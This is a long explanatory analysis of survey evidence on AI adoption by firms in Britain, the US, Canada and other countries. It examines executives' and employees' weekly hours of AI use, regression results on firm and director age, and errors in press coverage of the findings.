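The simple comparison only weakly supports the idea that younger firms are more likely to use AI. Each extra year of a firm's age is associated with 0.11 percentage points lower adoption, or about three points over 30 years. When the other characteristics are held fixed, each extra year is instead associated with 0.15 points higher adoption, or 4.5 points over 30 years.

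This can happen because older firms tend to have older directors. Suppose one firm is 30 years older than another and its directors are 13 years older on average (an invented figure). The firm's age adds 4.5 points to its expected adoption, but its directors' age subtracts 7.8. The older firm therefore ends up 3.3 points behind, the same gap as in the simple comparison. In the real data, differences in size, pay and industry will also affect the gap.

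The abstract is therefore right that younger British firms use AI slightly more, but wrong if read as saying that their youth is the reason. Mentioning firms with younger directors would have been more informative, because the evidence for them is much stronger. The abstract also puts the claim in the same sentence as the four-country figure of 69%, although the paper's evidence on firm age and adoption is entirely British. The body of the paper is more careful. It names productivity, employment, wages and directors' age as the most robust predictors and leaves out firm age, but does not mention that the sign changed. By the usual statistical tests, the reversed result for firm age is at least as strong as the result for productivity, which is one of the four predictors named.

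I would not go on to conclude that older firms are keener on AI.

When the regression is rerun on the number of technologies a firm uses, the link with firm age shrinks to zero instead of turning positive. The paper describes the two sets of results as consistent, which is true for size, pay and directors' age but not for firm age. The safest reading is that younger British firms show no sign of using AI more than otherwise similar older ones.

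By contrast, *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that younger firms were more likely to use AI than older firms of the same size and industry. Its data came from a 2019 government survey, conducted before chatbots were common. The two findings may also be compatible, because the American comparison held only size and industry fixed, so a firm's age could still reflect the age of the people running it. The British panel also excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, which include most start-ups.

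### Which comes first, AI or productivity?

More productive firms are somewhat more likely to use AI, but this does not show that AI made them more productive. It could have, since a firm that drafts bids or checks invoices faster can produce more with the same staff. But higher productivity could equally lead firms to adopt AI. A productive firm has more money to spend on software, and may have better records for machine learning and more staff who know how to use it.

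The timing of the data favours the second explanation. Productivity comes from each firm's latest available accounts, which cover a financial year that had already ended. For a firm that started using AI in the autumn of 2025, those accounts mostly or entirely cover the period before adoption. Firms that had used AI for several years are harder to judge.

The executives' own estimates also suggest that AI explains little of the link. On average, British executives thought AI had raised productivity by 0.29% over three years. Even if the whole gain went to the 71% of firms using AI, it would average only about 0.4% each, far smaller than the differences in productivity between firms. Firms on the same panel have since raised their estimate only to around 0.5%, according to the Bank of England's November 2026 Monetary Policy Report, quoted in Heaton (2026), *Half a per cent in three years*.

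The consultancy Cebr (2026), in a report for the bank HSBC, cites a larger estimate. A Bank for International Settlements study of more than 12,000 European and American firms estimated that adopting AI raises revenue per employee by about 4%. A gain of that size could explain part of the British pattern.

The result for productivity growth looks closer to evidence of an effect of AI, since it concerns change during 2025, when many firms were adopting it. But firms that are becoming more productive for other reasons may also be investing in new technology. The paper defines productivity growth as sales growth minus employment growth, so the measure also rises when a firm cuts staff while its sales stay flat. Neither sales growth nor employment growth has a clear link with adoption when the two are entered separately.

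Good management could produce both AI use and high productivity without either causing the other. In *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?*, Poquiz and Nguyen (2026) used a 2023 ONS survey that scored firms on practices such as monitoring targets, training workers and promoting on merit. Firms with higher scores were more likely to use AI. Coyle and colleagues add that AI adoption is more closely associated with this kind of organisational strength than adoption of other technologies is. The regression on the British panel cannot control for management because neither the panel's survey answers nor the company accounts include a measure of it.

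Poquiz and Nguyen also found that AI users and non-users had almost identical distributions of productivity in 2023, which seems to conflict with the British panel. The date may explain some of this, since only about 10% of firms in their survey used AI then. Their survey also left out financial services, one of the sectors that use AI most. And they compared the two groups by charting overlapping curves, where a link as modest as the panel's could be hard to see.

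Comparisons of whole industries leave the same uncertainty. In *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Batten (2026) compared industries' contributions to British productivity growth in 2023–25 with those in 2010–19. Contributions tended to improve more in industries with higher AI adoption, but adoption accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. Batten describes the result as a correlation. Finance uses AI heavily, yet it subtracted from productivity growth in 2023–25.

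The British panel may eventually provide better evidence. Its organisers plan to ask about AI twice a year, and the link to company accounts would let them compare a firm's productivity before and after it adopts AI with that of similar firms that have not. Firms would still choose when to adopt AI, so the comparison would need to separate its effect from that of whatever led them to adopt it.

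## How many hours a week executives use AI

The adoption rate does not show how much firms use AI, so the February survey relies on a question about executives' own use. Yotzov and colleagues asked how frequently they "personally use artificial intelligence technologies in a typical working week" and offered four answers: not at all, up to one hour, one to five hours, and more than five hours.

Across the four countries, 28% of executives answered "not at all" and 41% "up to 1 hour". Another 24% chose one to five hours, and 7% chose more than five. These answers were weighted and pooled in the same way as those on adoption.

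### How four answers became 1.5 hours

The average of 1.5 hours a week is an estimate, because executives chose from bands instead of giving exact hours. The calculation counts "not at all" as zero hours, "up to 1 hour" as 0.5, "1 to 5 hours" as 3 and "more than 5 hours" as 7.5. The 0.5 and the 3 are the midpoints of their bands. Because the top band has no upper limit, it has no midpoint, and the 7.5 is a judgement.

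Multiplying each value by the share of executives who gave that answer produces the published figure.

| Answer | Share of executives | Hours assigned | Hours added to the average | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 28% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Up to 1 hour | 41% | 0.5 | 0.205 | 14% |
| 1 to 5 hours | 24% | 3 | 0.72 | 50% |
| More than 5 hours | 7% | 7.5 | 0.525 | 36% |
| All executives | 100% | – | 1.45 | 100% |

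The heaviest users make up 7% of executives but account for over a third of the hours executives spend using AI. The 41% who use it for up to an hour a week account for about a seventh.

The typical executive uses AI for less time than the average. Since 69% of executives use it for an hour or less a week, including those who never use it, the median executive falls in the "up to 1 hour" band. If executives in that band are spread evenly across it, the median is about half an hour a week, a third of the average.

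The 1.45-hour average also includes the 28% of executives who don't use AI. Dividing it by the 72% who do gives an average of two hours a week per user. That is 5% of a 40-hour week, compared with a little under 4% for all executives.

### How much depends on the assigned values

Executives reported their hours in bands, so the average depends on where in each band they fall. If every executive were at the bottom of their band (almost nothing for "up to 1 hour", one hour for "1 to 5 hours" and five for "more than 5"), the average would be about 0.6 hours. If everyone were at the top, with ten hours for the open band, it would be about 2.3 hours, almost four times as high. The margin of error from surveying about 6,000 executives instead of all of them is much smaller, at around three minutes, ignoring the effect of weighting.

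Neither extreme is realistic, because the executives in a band won't all be at the same edge. But the midpoints may be slightly wrong too. The number of executives falls as the hours rise, so the "1 to 5 hours" band probably has more people near one hour than near five. If they average two hours instead of three, the overall average drops to 1.2 hours. The 7.5 hours assumed for the heaviest users could easily be too low, because someone who works with an AI assistant open all day might reach 20. Each hour added to that assumption raises the overall average by about four minutes, so assuming ten hours would raise it to 1.6 hours. Making both changes gives an average of 1.4 hours, close to the original estimate.

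The authors' figure is therefore a reasonable estimate, but "between one and two hours" would describe its precision better than "1.5".

Because the top band is open-ended, the published average also misses any increase in use within it. An executive who goes from six hours a week to sixteen still counts as 7.5 hours. As more executives become heavy users, the average will increasingly understate the growth in their use.

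Executives also had to decide for themselves what counts as time spent using AI. If software transcribes an hour-long meeting, an executive may count the full hour or only the two minutes spent reading the summary. Someone who reads an AI-written answer above search results may not count it at all. An AI agent can work for an hour while the person who started it does something else, and executives may differ on whether to count that hour. Time is also a poor measure of value, because a tool that drafts a contract in one minute adds less time to the total than one that needs twenty attempts.

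### Where "one quarter" comes from

Many accounts of the survey say that a quarter of executives do not use AI. The statement comes from the February abstract by Yotzov and colleagues. The March revision dropped it, but a Federal Reserve research listing still showed the old abstract in July 2026.

Rounding the 28% of executives who reported no AI use to a quarter is loose, but not a serious error. In Britain the share was 25%, so the other countries must average more than 28%.

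In a Federal Reserve Board note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) reports that 35% of the American executives surveyed used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours. Given the survey paper's assigned values, about 9% must have used it for more than five hours to produce the American average of 1.7 hours, which leaves about 27% who did not use it. If 25% of the British executives and 27% of the Americans did not use AI, the share among the German and Australian executives together must be about 30% for the overall figure to be 28%.

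A slide from Yotzov and colleagues' March 2026 talk is more misleading. They titled their chart of these results "Most use it a few hours a week, one quarter never uses it", but only 31% of executives use AI for more than one hour a week.

### Two mistakes in the press

Tom's Hardware's *Over 80% of companies report no productivity gains from AI so far* states in both its headline and its text that a third of executives use AI. The correct figure is 72%. The writer may have misread "over two thirds" in the abstract. The article's figures are also inconsistent, because it reports that a quarter of executives do not use AI, which leaves about 40% unaccounted for.

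ITPro's *CEOs aren't seeing any AI productivity gains* gives the right share of users but reports the average of 1.5 hours a week as a maximum, saying that two-thirds of top executives "use it for 1.5 hours a week at most". The share who use AI but for no more than 1.5 hours is about 44%. This includes the 41% who use it for up to an hour, plus another 3% if the people in the one-to-five-hour band are spread evenly. Nearly a third of executives use AI for more than an hour and 7% for more than five, whereas the ITPro wording implies that there are hardly any heavier users.

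The abstract makes both mistakes easier. In the revised version, Yotzov and colleagues report that over two thirds of executives "regularly use AI" and then give "their usage rate" as an average of 1.5 hours. "Their" seems to refer to the executives who use AI, but those executives average about two hours. The 1.5-hour average includes non-users. The NBER summary pairs the two numbers in much the same way. "Regularly" is also generous, because an executive who asks a chatbot one question in a typical week falls in the "up to 1 hour" band and counts as a regular user.

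Zillman's (2026) Fortune article, *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They're hardly using it themselves*, avoided the errors in other news reports. It gave the share of executives who chose each of the four answers, so readers can see that hours of use vary widely around the average.

### Differences between countries

Executives in the United States averaged 1.7 hours a week, compared with 1.5 in Australia and 1.4 in both Britain and Germany. These differences are small relative to the uncertainty about the values assigned to each band of hours, but that uncertainty matters less for comparisons because every country's average uses the same values. The gap between the United States and Britain is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remains whether all executives are counted at the bottom of their band or at the top. Australia's average comes from only 602 firms, and its margin of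 error includes the averages for the other three countries.

If the estimate of 27% non-users in the United States is about right, American executives who use AI average about 2.3 hours a week, compared with 1.8 for British users. This longer use explains the American lead, since a slightly smaller share of executives use AI in the United States than in Britain.

Executives' personal use of AI differs between countries in a different pattern from firm adoption. American firms were 13 percentage points more likely to use AI than German firms and 19 points more likely than Australian firms, but American executives reported using it no more than about 20 minutes a week longer than executives in the other countries. Australian executives, whose firms had the lowest adoption rate of the four countries, reported slightly more hours than British and German executives.

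### The rise in Britain during 2025

Members of the British panel had answered the same question in February and March 2025. Over the following months, the share who did not use AI fell from 45% to 25%.

| Answer | February to March 2025 | November 2025 to January 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 45% | 25% | −20 |
| Up to 1 hour | 36% | 45% | +9 |
| 1 to 5 hours | 15% | 23% | +8 |
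| More than 5 hours | 4% | 6% | +2 |
| Average | 0.9 hours | 1.4 hours | – |

Yotzov and colleagues put the increase in the average at around 50%. This is one of the most reliable results on executives' use, because the average rises by about half whether everyone is assumed to be at the bottom, middle or top of their band.

Most of the British increase came from new users. The share of executives using AI rose from 55% to 75%, while the average among users rose only from about 1.7 to 1.8 hours a week. If that average had not changed, the growth in users would still have produced about four fifths of the increase.

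Existing users may still have increased their use of AI. New users of a tool usually use it less than people who have had it for a year, so an influx of beginners should have lowered the average per user. Instead, the average rose slightly, and the share using AI for more than an hour a week rose from 19% to 29%. Either many of the beginners took to AI quickly, or existing users began to use it more. The paper compares the two rounds without following individual executives, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

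### Chief executives and finance chiefs

In both the United States and Britain, chief executives used AI more than other respondents. The paper charts the British answers by position but does not give an average for each group, so the last row of the table estimates those averages by applying the paper's assigned values to the shares in the chart.

| Answer | CEOs | Finance chiefs | Other senior executives |
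|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 24% | 24% | 26% |
| Up to 1 hour | 34% | 50% | 38% |
| 1 to 5 hours | 27% | 23% | 25% |
| More than 5 hours | 15% | 3% | 12% |
| Calculated average | 2.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.8 hours |

CEOs and finance chiefs were equally likely to use AI at all, but CEOs were five times as likely to use it for more than five hours a week. This accounts for nearly all of the gap between their averages of 2.1 and 1.2 hours, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the 7.5 hours assigned to the top band. If the heaviest users average 12 hours instead, CEOs would average about 2.8 hours and finance chiefs about 1.3.

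The British average mostly reflects finance chiefs, who made up about 64% of the panel's respondents between 2017 and 2025, while CEOs made up 14%. Weighting the three averages by these shares, and counting everyone else as "other senior executives", gives 1.4 hours, which matches the published British average. A panel made up only of CEOs would have reported an average about 50% higher.

This weakens the headline of Zillman's article, which singles out CEOs as people who hardly use AI. The article's figures are for executives of all kinds, and those in America averaged 1.7 hours a week, slightly less than the 1.8 hours reported by American employees. Since CEOs used AI more than the other American respondents, their average must be above 1.7 hours and may well be above 1.8.

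The paper does not explain why CEOs use AI more. Chatbots may suit their work better, since they write speeches, prepare for meetings and read up on unfamiliar subjects. A finance director needs exact figures, often works with confidential accounts, and has more to lose if a chatbot gets a number wrong.

The CEOs and CFOs may also work at different kinds of firms. The British panel's recruiters prefer CFOs, so the CEOs who take part probably tend to run smaller firms without a finance director. Some of these CEOs will do work that a larger company gives to a marketing or legal department, and may use AI for it. The comparison by position does not adjust for firm size or industry, so it cannot show whether the job itself explains the difference.

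### Younger directors, more hours

Yotzov and colleagues also regressed British executives' weekly hours of AI use on the same firm characteristics as in their adoption regression, using the latest answer from each of 2,642 firms.

Directors' age is the characteristic most clearly linked to AI use. Where directors are ten years older on average, the executive who answers the survey uses AI for about 0.3 hours (18 minutes) less a week, or about a fifth of the 1.4-hour average. The likely range is roughly 6 to 30 minutes. These estimates hold firm size, pay, productivity, firm age and industry fixed.

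The regression uses the average age of all the firm's directors, not the respondent's own age. A 45-year-old finance director, for example, may sit on a board whose members average 65. The link with the respondent's own age could therefore be stronger than this result suggests, but the company accounts do not show which director filled in the questionnaire.

Other differences disappear or become uncertain once the regression compares similar firms. In both the United States and Britain, executives at older firms use AI less in the simple comparison. In the British regression, the link with firm age falls to zero when the other characteristics are held fixed. According to the paper's introduction, executives also use AI more at better-paying firms. In the simple comparison, doubling a firm's average wage is associated with about nine more minutes of use a week. The estimate is only slightly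 smaller in the full regression, but its margin of error then includes zero.

### Can executives' use stand in for the firm's?

Yotzov and colleagues describe executives' personal use of AI as "another useful proxy for AI adoption more broadly", for two reasons. Executives who use AI themselves may spread it through the firm, because they can tell their staff to use it when they see an opportunity. They also know their own use better than that of everyone else in the business, so their answers about personal use should contain fewer errors.

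The British data offer some support for this. Personal use and adoption both rose during 2025, and both are higher at firms with younger directors. An executive who has never tried a chatbot may also find it hard to judge where the firm could use one.

But executives can order others to use AI without using it themselves. Zillman describes companies that pay cash bonuses for using AI, track how much their workers use it, and consider enthusiasm for it in performance reviews, while most of their leaders are only casual users. If that is common, an executive's own hours may be a poor measure of how much the staff use AI.

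The two measures also differ in how they vary with firm size. Among similar British firms, one with twice as many employees is about 3.5 percentage points more likely to use AI, but the estimated difference in its executive's use is less than a minute a week. If executives' personal use were a good proxy for adoption, it should also be higher at larger firms. Large firms may lead on adoption partly because they have more departments in which somebody might use AI, and executives' hours could still track how much the average employee uses it. In that case, the hours would be a proxy for intensity of use rather than adoption.

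The British figures for 2025 also cast doubt on using executives' personal use of AI to track adoption by firms. Early in the year, 55% of executives used AI themselves and 61% said their firm did. By the turn of the year, the figures were 75% and 71%. Personal use rose by 20 points and firm use by 10, so anyone who relied on personal use to track adoption would have overestimated its growth by 10 points.

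Part of the reason may be that the two questions cover different kinds of AI. The AI that executives use themselves is probably mostly chatbots and office assistants, whereas the firm's use includes machine learning and robotics. A fruit packer might sort every apple with cameras and image-processing software while its finance director never opens a chatbot. The owner of a small building company might spend four hours a week drafting quotes with a chatbot that no one else there uses.

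The result also depends on who answers. British CEOs average 2.1 hours a week and finance chiefs 1.2, so a firm could appear to use AI more simply because its CEO filled in the questionnaire. This matters less for the panel as a whole, as long as the mix of respondents stays the same. It is a serious problem for comparisons between countries, because the US and British panels have different mixes of positions.

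The argument about measurement error is right that a finance director at a company of 2,000 people knows more about their own habits than about everyone else's. But the director is an unusual employee, and an accurate answer about their own use is not necessarily a better guide to the other 1,999 people than a rough answer about the whole company.

Reports of personal use are also prone to error. People find it hard to recall how long they spent on something they did in short bursts, and some may want to look up to date. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report that their firms use AI, which would inflate the results of surveys like this one, though he adds that more research is needed to find out whether the effect is meaningful. The same pressure could affect answers about personal use, since an executive who has just told the whole company to adopt AI may not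 want to answer "not at all".

The same executives answered both questions, so the proxy could be tested with the existing data by comparing the adoption rate among firms whose executives use AI for more than five hours a week with the rate among firms whose executives never use it. The paper does not report this comparison. Even a strong link would need careful interpretation, because one person gives both answers.

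## How much employees use AI at work

Yotzov and colleagues also asked staff in the United States directly how much they use AI, through the December 2025 Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, a monthly survey of people aged 20 to 64. The roughly 3,000 people who answered the AI questions used AI for an average of about 1.8 hours a week. A survey of around 2,000 British employees in the same month gave an average of about two hours, but the paper reports this only in a footnote and doesn't describe the survey. The executives' averages were slightly lower, at 1.7 hours in the United States and 1.4 in Britain.

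The American average covers people who had worked for pay in the previous week and passed attention checks. The authors reweighted the answers to match the US population by age, sex, education and earnings. The paper calls these people employees, but the 1.8-hour average also includes contractors and the self-employed. The authors excluded those groups only when reporting workers' views on how AI has affected, or will affect, jobs and productivity.

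### Two different questions about hours

The researchers asked executives and employees the same questions about AI's effects but different questions about hours, although the paper's introduction describes the questions as the same.

| | Executives | American workers |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Any AI | Generative AI |
| Period | A typical working week | Last week |
| What counts | Personal use, for any purpose | Time "actively using" it for the job |
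| Form of answer | One of four weekly bands | Average time on the days they used it |
| Non-users | Zero hours | Zero hours |

Most of these differences should make the executives' figure higher. A finance director could count an evening spent planning a holiday with a chatbot, or software that sorts invoices by machine learning. A worker who followed the instructions would leave out both, along with any time an AI tool ran in the background.

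The bands have the opposite effect, because an executive who uses AI for 20 hours a week is counted as using it for 7.5. A question about time per day can record heavier use, since four hours a day for five days comes to 20 hours a week. The paper does not estimate the size of any of these effects, so we don't know what the executives' average would have been on the workers' question.

### Checking the 1.8 hours

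The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming track generative AI use through a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, reports that workers spent 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in the first estimate, from late 2024.

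In a 40-hour week, 6.3% is about 2.5 hours and 4.1% is about 1.6 hours. In a 35-hour week, 6.3% would be 2.2 hours. The December survey's 1.8 hours is between 1.6 and 2.5, as expected, but if the tracker's figure had risen steadily, it would have been about 2.2 hours by then.

The tracker's estimate is less precise than a figure with a decimal place would normally be, because the researchers calculate it from ranges. According to the notes to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week report whether they did so on one workday, more than one or every workday. They then choose one of four bands for how long they actively used it on such a day, divided at 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. The researchers calculate the lowest and highest weekly totals that fit these answers and take the midpoint.

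Someone who works five eight-hour days and uses AI for between 15 minutes and an hour each day could use it for anywhere from 1.25 to 5 hours a week. The method records the midpoint, about 3.1 hours, or 8% of the week. For late 2024, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives a range of 1% to 7% of hours for all workers, or 24 minutes to 2.8 hours of a 40-hour week. The rise since then is more reliable than the level because the method has stayed the same.

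Recruitment is another possible weakness. The tracker uses a commercial panel of people who join online and receive a small payment, and who may be more comfortable with technology than other workers. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports, however, that the survey closely matches official statistics on earnings, hours and working from home. The tracker's estimate of ChatGPT use also agrees with that of a survey that selected addresses at random and included people without internet access.

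Like the executives' figures, hours of use do not measure how much work AI does. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), from the polling company Gallup, reports that frequent AI users say they now spend less time searching and writing.

### How many workers use AI, and how often

Gallup measures how often employees use AI, not how many hours they use it. It surveyed 23,717 American employees in February 2026. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that half used AI in their role, 28% used it at least a few times a week and 13% used it daily. The margin of error is under one percentage point.

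The "half" includes some very light users. *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (The Common Sense, 2026) reports that respondents chose from seven answers between "daily" and "never", and that Gallup counts anyone who uses AI at least a few times a year. The tracker's question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 40.7% said yes in November 2025 and 45.2% in May 2026. A smaller share, 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, had used it in the previous week.

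The table shows Gallup's results over a year. The figures for 2025 come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and The HR Digest, and the latest come from Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

| Gallup survey | Use AI at least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily | Say their organisation has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% | – |
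| Third quarter 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% | – |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% | 38% |
| First quarter 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 47% |

Daily use of AI almost doubled, while the share of people using it at all grew by less than a third. Measuring only whether people use AI would have missed much of the change.

Quasa's *Survey* (2026) reports a July 2026 SurveyMonkey poll in which 29% of respondents used AI daily, about twice Gallup's figure. The poll had only 1,686 respondents and included students as well as workers, so Gallup's estimate is better for employees. Chalfant's *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (2026) covers a separate study by Gallup and two non-profit organisations, which found that 28% of employees used AI at least weekly, close to the figures in the table.

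### Do bosses use AI less than their staff?

Zillman bases the claim that business leaders use AI less than their workers on the two American averages. These averages come from people who do not necessarily work at the same firms, as the article points out.

The American gap of about six minutes a week is too small to support the claim. The executives' average alone has a margin of error of about eight minutes, before allowing for the weighting. The gap also depends on the value of 7.5 hours a week assigned to users in the top band. If American executives in that band actually average nine hours, executives would have the slightly higher average overall.

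The gap is wider in Britain, where employees averaged about 36 minutes a week more than executives. To close it, the executives who use AI most would have to average about 18 hours a week instead of 7.5. But most of the British panel are finance chiefs, and British CEOs average about 2.1 hours, much the same as employees. This suggests that finance chiefs, rather than CEOs, use AI less than the average employee.

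Executives and workers average similar hours, but executives seem more likely to use AI, and the workers who do use it seem to spend more time on it. Around 73% of American executives use AI in a typical week. If about 41% of the workers in the December survey used generative AI, as in the tracker a month earlier, their average of 1.8 hours works out at about 4.4 hours per user, compared with about 2.3 hours for executives. This comparison combines two surveys and is affected by the problems with the executives' bands, but the difference is large.

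Gallup offers a fairer test because it asked people at every level the same question. According to Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* (2026), 67% of leaders in organisations that provide AI tools used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 52% of managers and 46% of "individual contributors" (staff who do not manage anyone). Gallup asked how often people use AI, so some staff may use it less often than their bosses but for longer.

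Much of the gap between leaders and staff probably reflects differences in their work. Kemp points out that leaders are more likely to have jobs they could do remotely, with plenty of analysis, planning and communication. Bick and colleagues find the highest adoption in management and professional occupations, especially business, finance and computing, and the lowest in personal services. The average for "staff" includes care workers and waiters, who have few uses for a chatbot at work. None of these surveys compares leaders with staff who do similar work, such as a finance director and the accountants in the same department, and the gap there could be quite different.

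### Using AI at a firm that has not adopted it

At the end of 2025, when executives were answering the NBER survey, 46% of American employees told Gallup that they used AI at work. Only 38% said their organisation had integrated AI to improve how it operates, The HR Digest reports, and 41% said it had not. The rest presumably did not know.

At least 8% of employees must therefore have been using AI at an organisation that, as far as they knew, had not adopted it. This minimum assumes that everyone at the adopting organisations used AI. In February 2026, 28% of employees used AI at least a few times a week. If about half the employees at adopting organisations did so, as the Axios figures suggest, they accounted for roughly 20 of those 28 percentage points. The remaining 8% or so of employees, more than a quarter of all frequent users, worked somewhere that had not adopted AI or where they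 did not know that it had.

Besides free chatbots, these employees may be using an AI assistant that a supplier has added to the firm's existing software, or a small subscription that a team pays for from its own budget without telling head office. Employees can use any of these without the finance director signing a contract, and the free tools don't appear in the accounts.

Many workplaces also have no rules that would reveal such use. In the SurveyMonkey poll, 55% of workers said their employer had no official policy on AI. Some of those employers may have a policy that their staff have not heard of, but employees who don't know of a policy have no reason to ask permission or report their AI use.

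Employees have a reason to hide their AI use if their firm forbids it. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* repeats a news report that nearly half of American employees use banned AI tools at work. The figure cannot be a share of all employees, because only about half use AI at all and nearly all of them would have to be breaking the rules. It may be a share of AI users instead. Outright opposition from employers seems to be less common than support. In the *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy*, by the technology trade association CCIA, workers said their employers were twice as likely to support generative AI as to oppose it.

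Employees, too, can be unaware of their employer's AI use. A warehouse worker, for example, may not know that head office uses machine learning to forecast sales. Executives at American firms employing roughly 78% of workers said their business used AI, but only 38% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had "integrated" AI to improve its practices. Even if everyone who did not know worked for an adopter, the employees' figure would reach only about 59%. Differences between the surveys may also explain part of the gap. An organisation can use AI somewhere without having integrated it to improve its practices, and Gallup includes government employees, whose employers the US panel leaves out.

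An executive answering for the firm has to rely on what the firm has bought and what staff happen to have mentioned. Asking a few employees would not show how many use AI, because use varies so much among people in the same job. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow", with rates above 20% in four in five occupations but above 70% in only one in six. An executive's report that the firm uses AI therefore gives little idea of how many employees do. Even if every American worker who used generative AI in November 2025 had worked at one of the firms that reported using AI, only about half of those firms' staff would have been users.

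## How deeply firms use AI: Canadian answers and American spending

Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge that the adoption rate does not measure how intensively firms use AI. Hours of personal use don't measure it either. Two other surveys come closer to doing so. In Canada, central bank researchers asked executives how much their firms used AI, and in the United States, the Atlanta Fed asked its panel how much firms spent on it.

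### Three adoption rates from one Canadian survey

The Bank of Canada regularly surveys executives in its Business Leaders' Pulse. In December 2025, while the February survey was under way in other countries, the Bank added several similar questions about AI. *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications* (Chawla and Arnburg, 2026) analyses the 314 responses. About 70% of the Canadian executives personally used AI in a typical working week, close to the 72% in the February survey.

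The executives then reported how much their firm used AI "in producing goods or delivering services". Eight percent reported significant use, 21% moderate use, and 29% very infrequent use, which included experiments and pilot projects. Another 11% planned to start within a year, and the rest had no such plans or did not know.

The adoption rate therefore depends on how much a firm must use AI to count as a user. The ranges in this table are rough 95% margins of error, calculated as if the firms were a random sample.

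| What counts as adoption | Share of firms | Likely range | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant use | 8% | 5–11% | 25 |
| Moderate or significant use | 29% | 24–34% | 91 |
| Any use, including experiments | 58% | 53–63% | 182 |
| Any use, or plans to start within a year | 69% | 64–74% | 217 |

Most Canadian firms use AI in their operations, but Chawla and Arnburg report that more than half either use it infrequently or neither use it nor plan to. Both statements are true because the 29% of firms that use AI very infrequently are counted in both groups.

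The February survey counts any current use, so its 69% is most comparable to the Canadian 58%. (The table's last row also shows 69%, but the match is a coincidence, since that figure includes firms that do not use AI yet.) The Canadian question is narrower. A furniture maker whose personnel office uses a chatbot to write job advertisements uses AI in the business, but its chief executive might reasonably answer that AI plays no part in making furniture.

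The Canadian questionnaire does not define "moderate" or "significant", so two executives whose firms both use AI to answer a third of customer enquiries could choose different answers. The 8% is the share of executives who consider their firm's use significant, which is still more informative than knowing only that their firms use AI.

#### Larger firms experiment more

About two fifths of Canadian firms with fewer than 20 employees neither used AI nor planned to within a year, compared with about one fifth of larger firms. But Chawla and Arnburg find that similar shares of both groups reported moderate or significant use. The gap arose mainly because larger firms were more likely to experiment with AI.

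If the same is true in Britain, much of large firms' lead in the British panel may come from pilot projects.

Firms with fewer than 20 employees make up 41% of the Canadian sample but about 91% of all Canadian firms. Weighting them by their true share would lower the proportion of firms using AI or planning to by about ten percentage points. It would barely change the 29% with moderate or significant use, because such use varies little with firm size.

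The differences between industries are harder to interpret. Around a quarter of manufacturers reported moderate or significant use, and over a third reported infrequent or experimental use. The highest use was in a group that combines accommodation and food with professional services. In the British panel, accommodation and food had the lowest adoption and professional services had the highest, so their combined average is a poor guide to either.

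#### The limits of 314 answers

The Bank of Canada recruits firms to match each region's and industry's share of economic output, not its share of businesses. Chawla and Arnburg explain that the survey is meant to help assess the economy as a whole, not to produce representative estimates for firms. Results for small groups are especially uncertain. For example, Chawla and Arnburg report that Quebec and Ontario lead in adoption, but only about 44 of the firms were from Quebec.

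Other Canadian estimates range from about 15% in a Statistics Canada survey to over 90% in one by the accountancy firm KPMG. The Statistics Canada figure is the share of firms that planned to use AI in their operations over the next 12 months. Chawla and Arnburg describe their results as broadly in line with that survey, and the 15% is close to the 11% of firms in their own survey that planned to start using AI. But if the Statistics Canada figure includes firms that already use AI and plan to continue, the comparable figure in Chawla and Arnburg's survey is 69%, far above 15%.

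### Why some firms stay out

Most of the Canadian firms with no plans to use AI said it was not useful to them. Fewer mentioned a shortage of skilled staff or incompatibility with their hardware or software. Only about 90 firms were in this group, so the order of the less common reasons is uncertain.

American finance chiefs gave different reasons in the CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”*, report that 42% of firms that had not invested in AI considered the technology too immature. Untrained staff and privacy concerns came next, at 36% each, and only 21% said AI did not apply to their industry.

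In the American survey, the question went to all firms that had not invested in AI in 2025, many of which intended to invest in 2026. In the Canadian survey, it went only to non-users that did not plan to start within a year, the firms least likely to see a use for AI. The Canadian list of answers also had no option for immature technology, so an executive who thought AI was not good enough yet might have answered that it was not useful to the firm. We therefore can't conclude that Canadian non-users have ruled out AI permanently.

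### What American firms spend

In March 2026, executives in the US panel reported how much their firm had spent on AI in 2025 and how much they expected it to spend in 2026. Spending included software, subscriptions, hardware, training and support from IT staff. In *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) put the employment-weighted average at $1,358 per employee for 2025 and $2,068 for 2026, an increase of about 50%.

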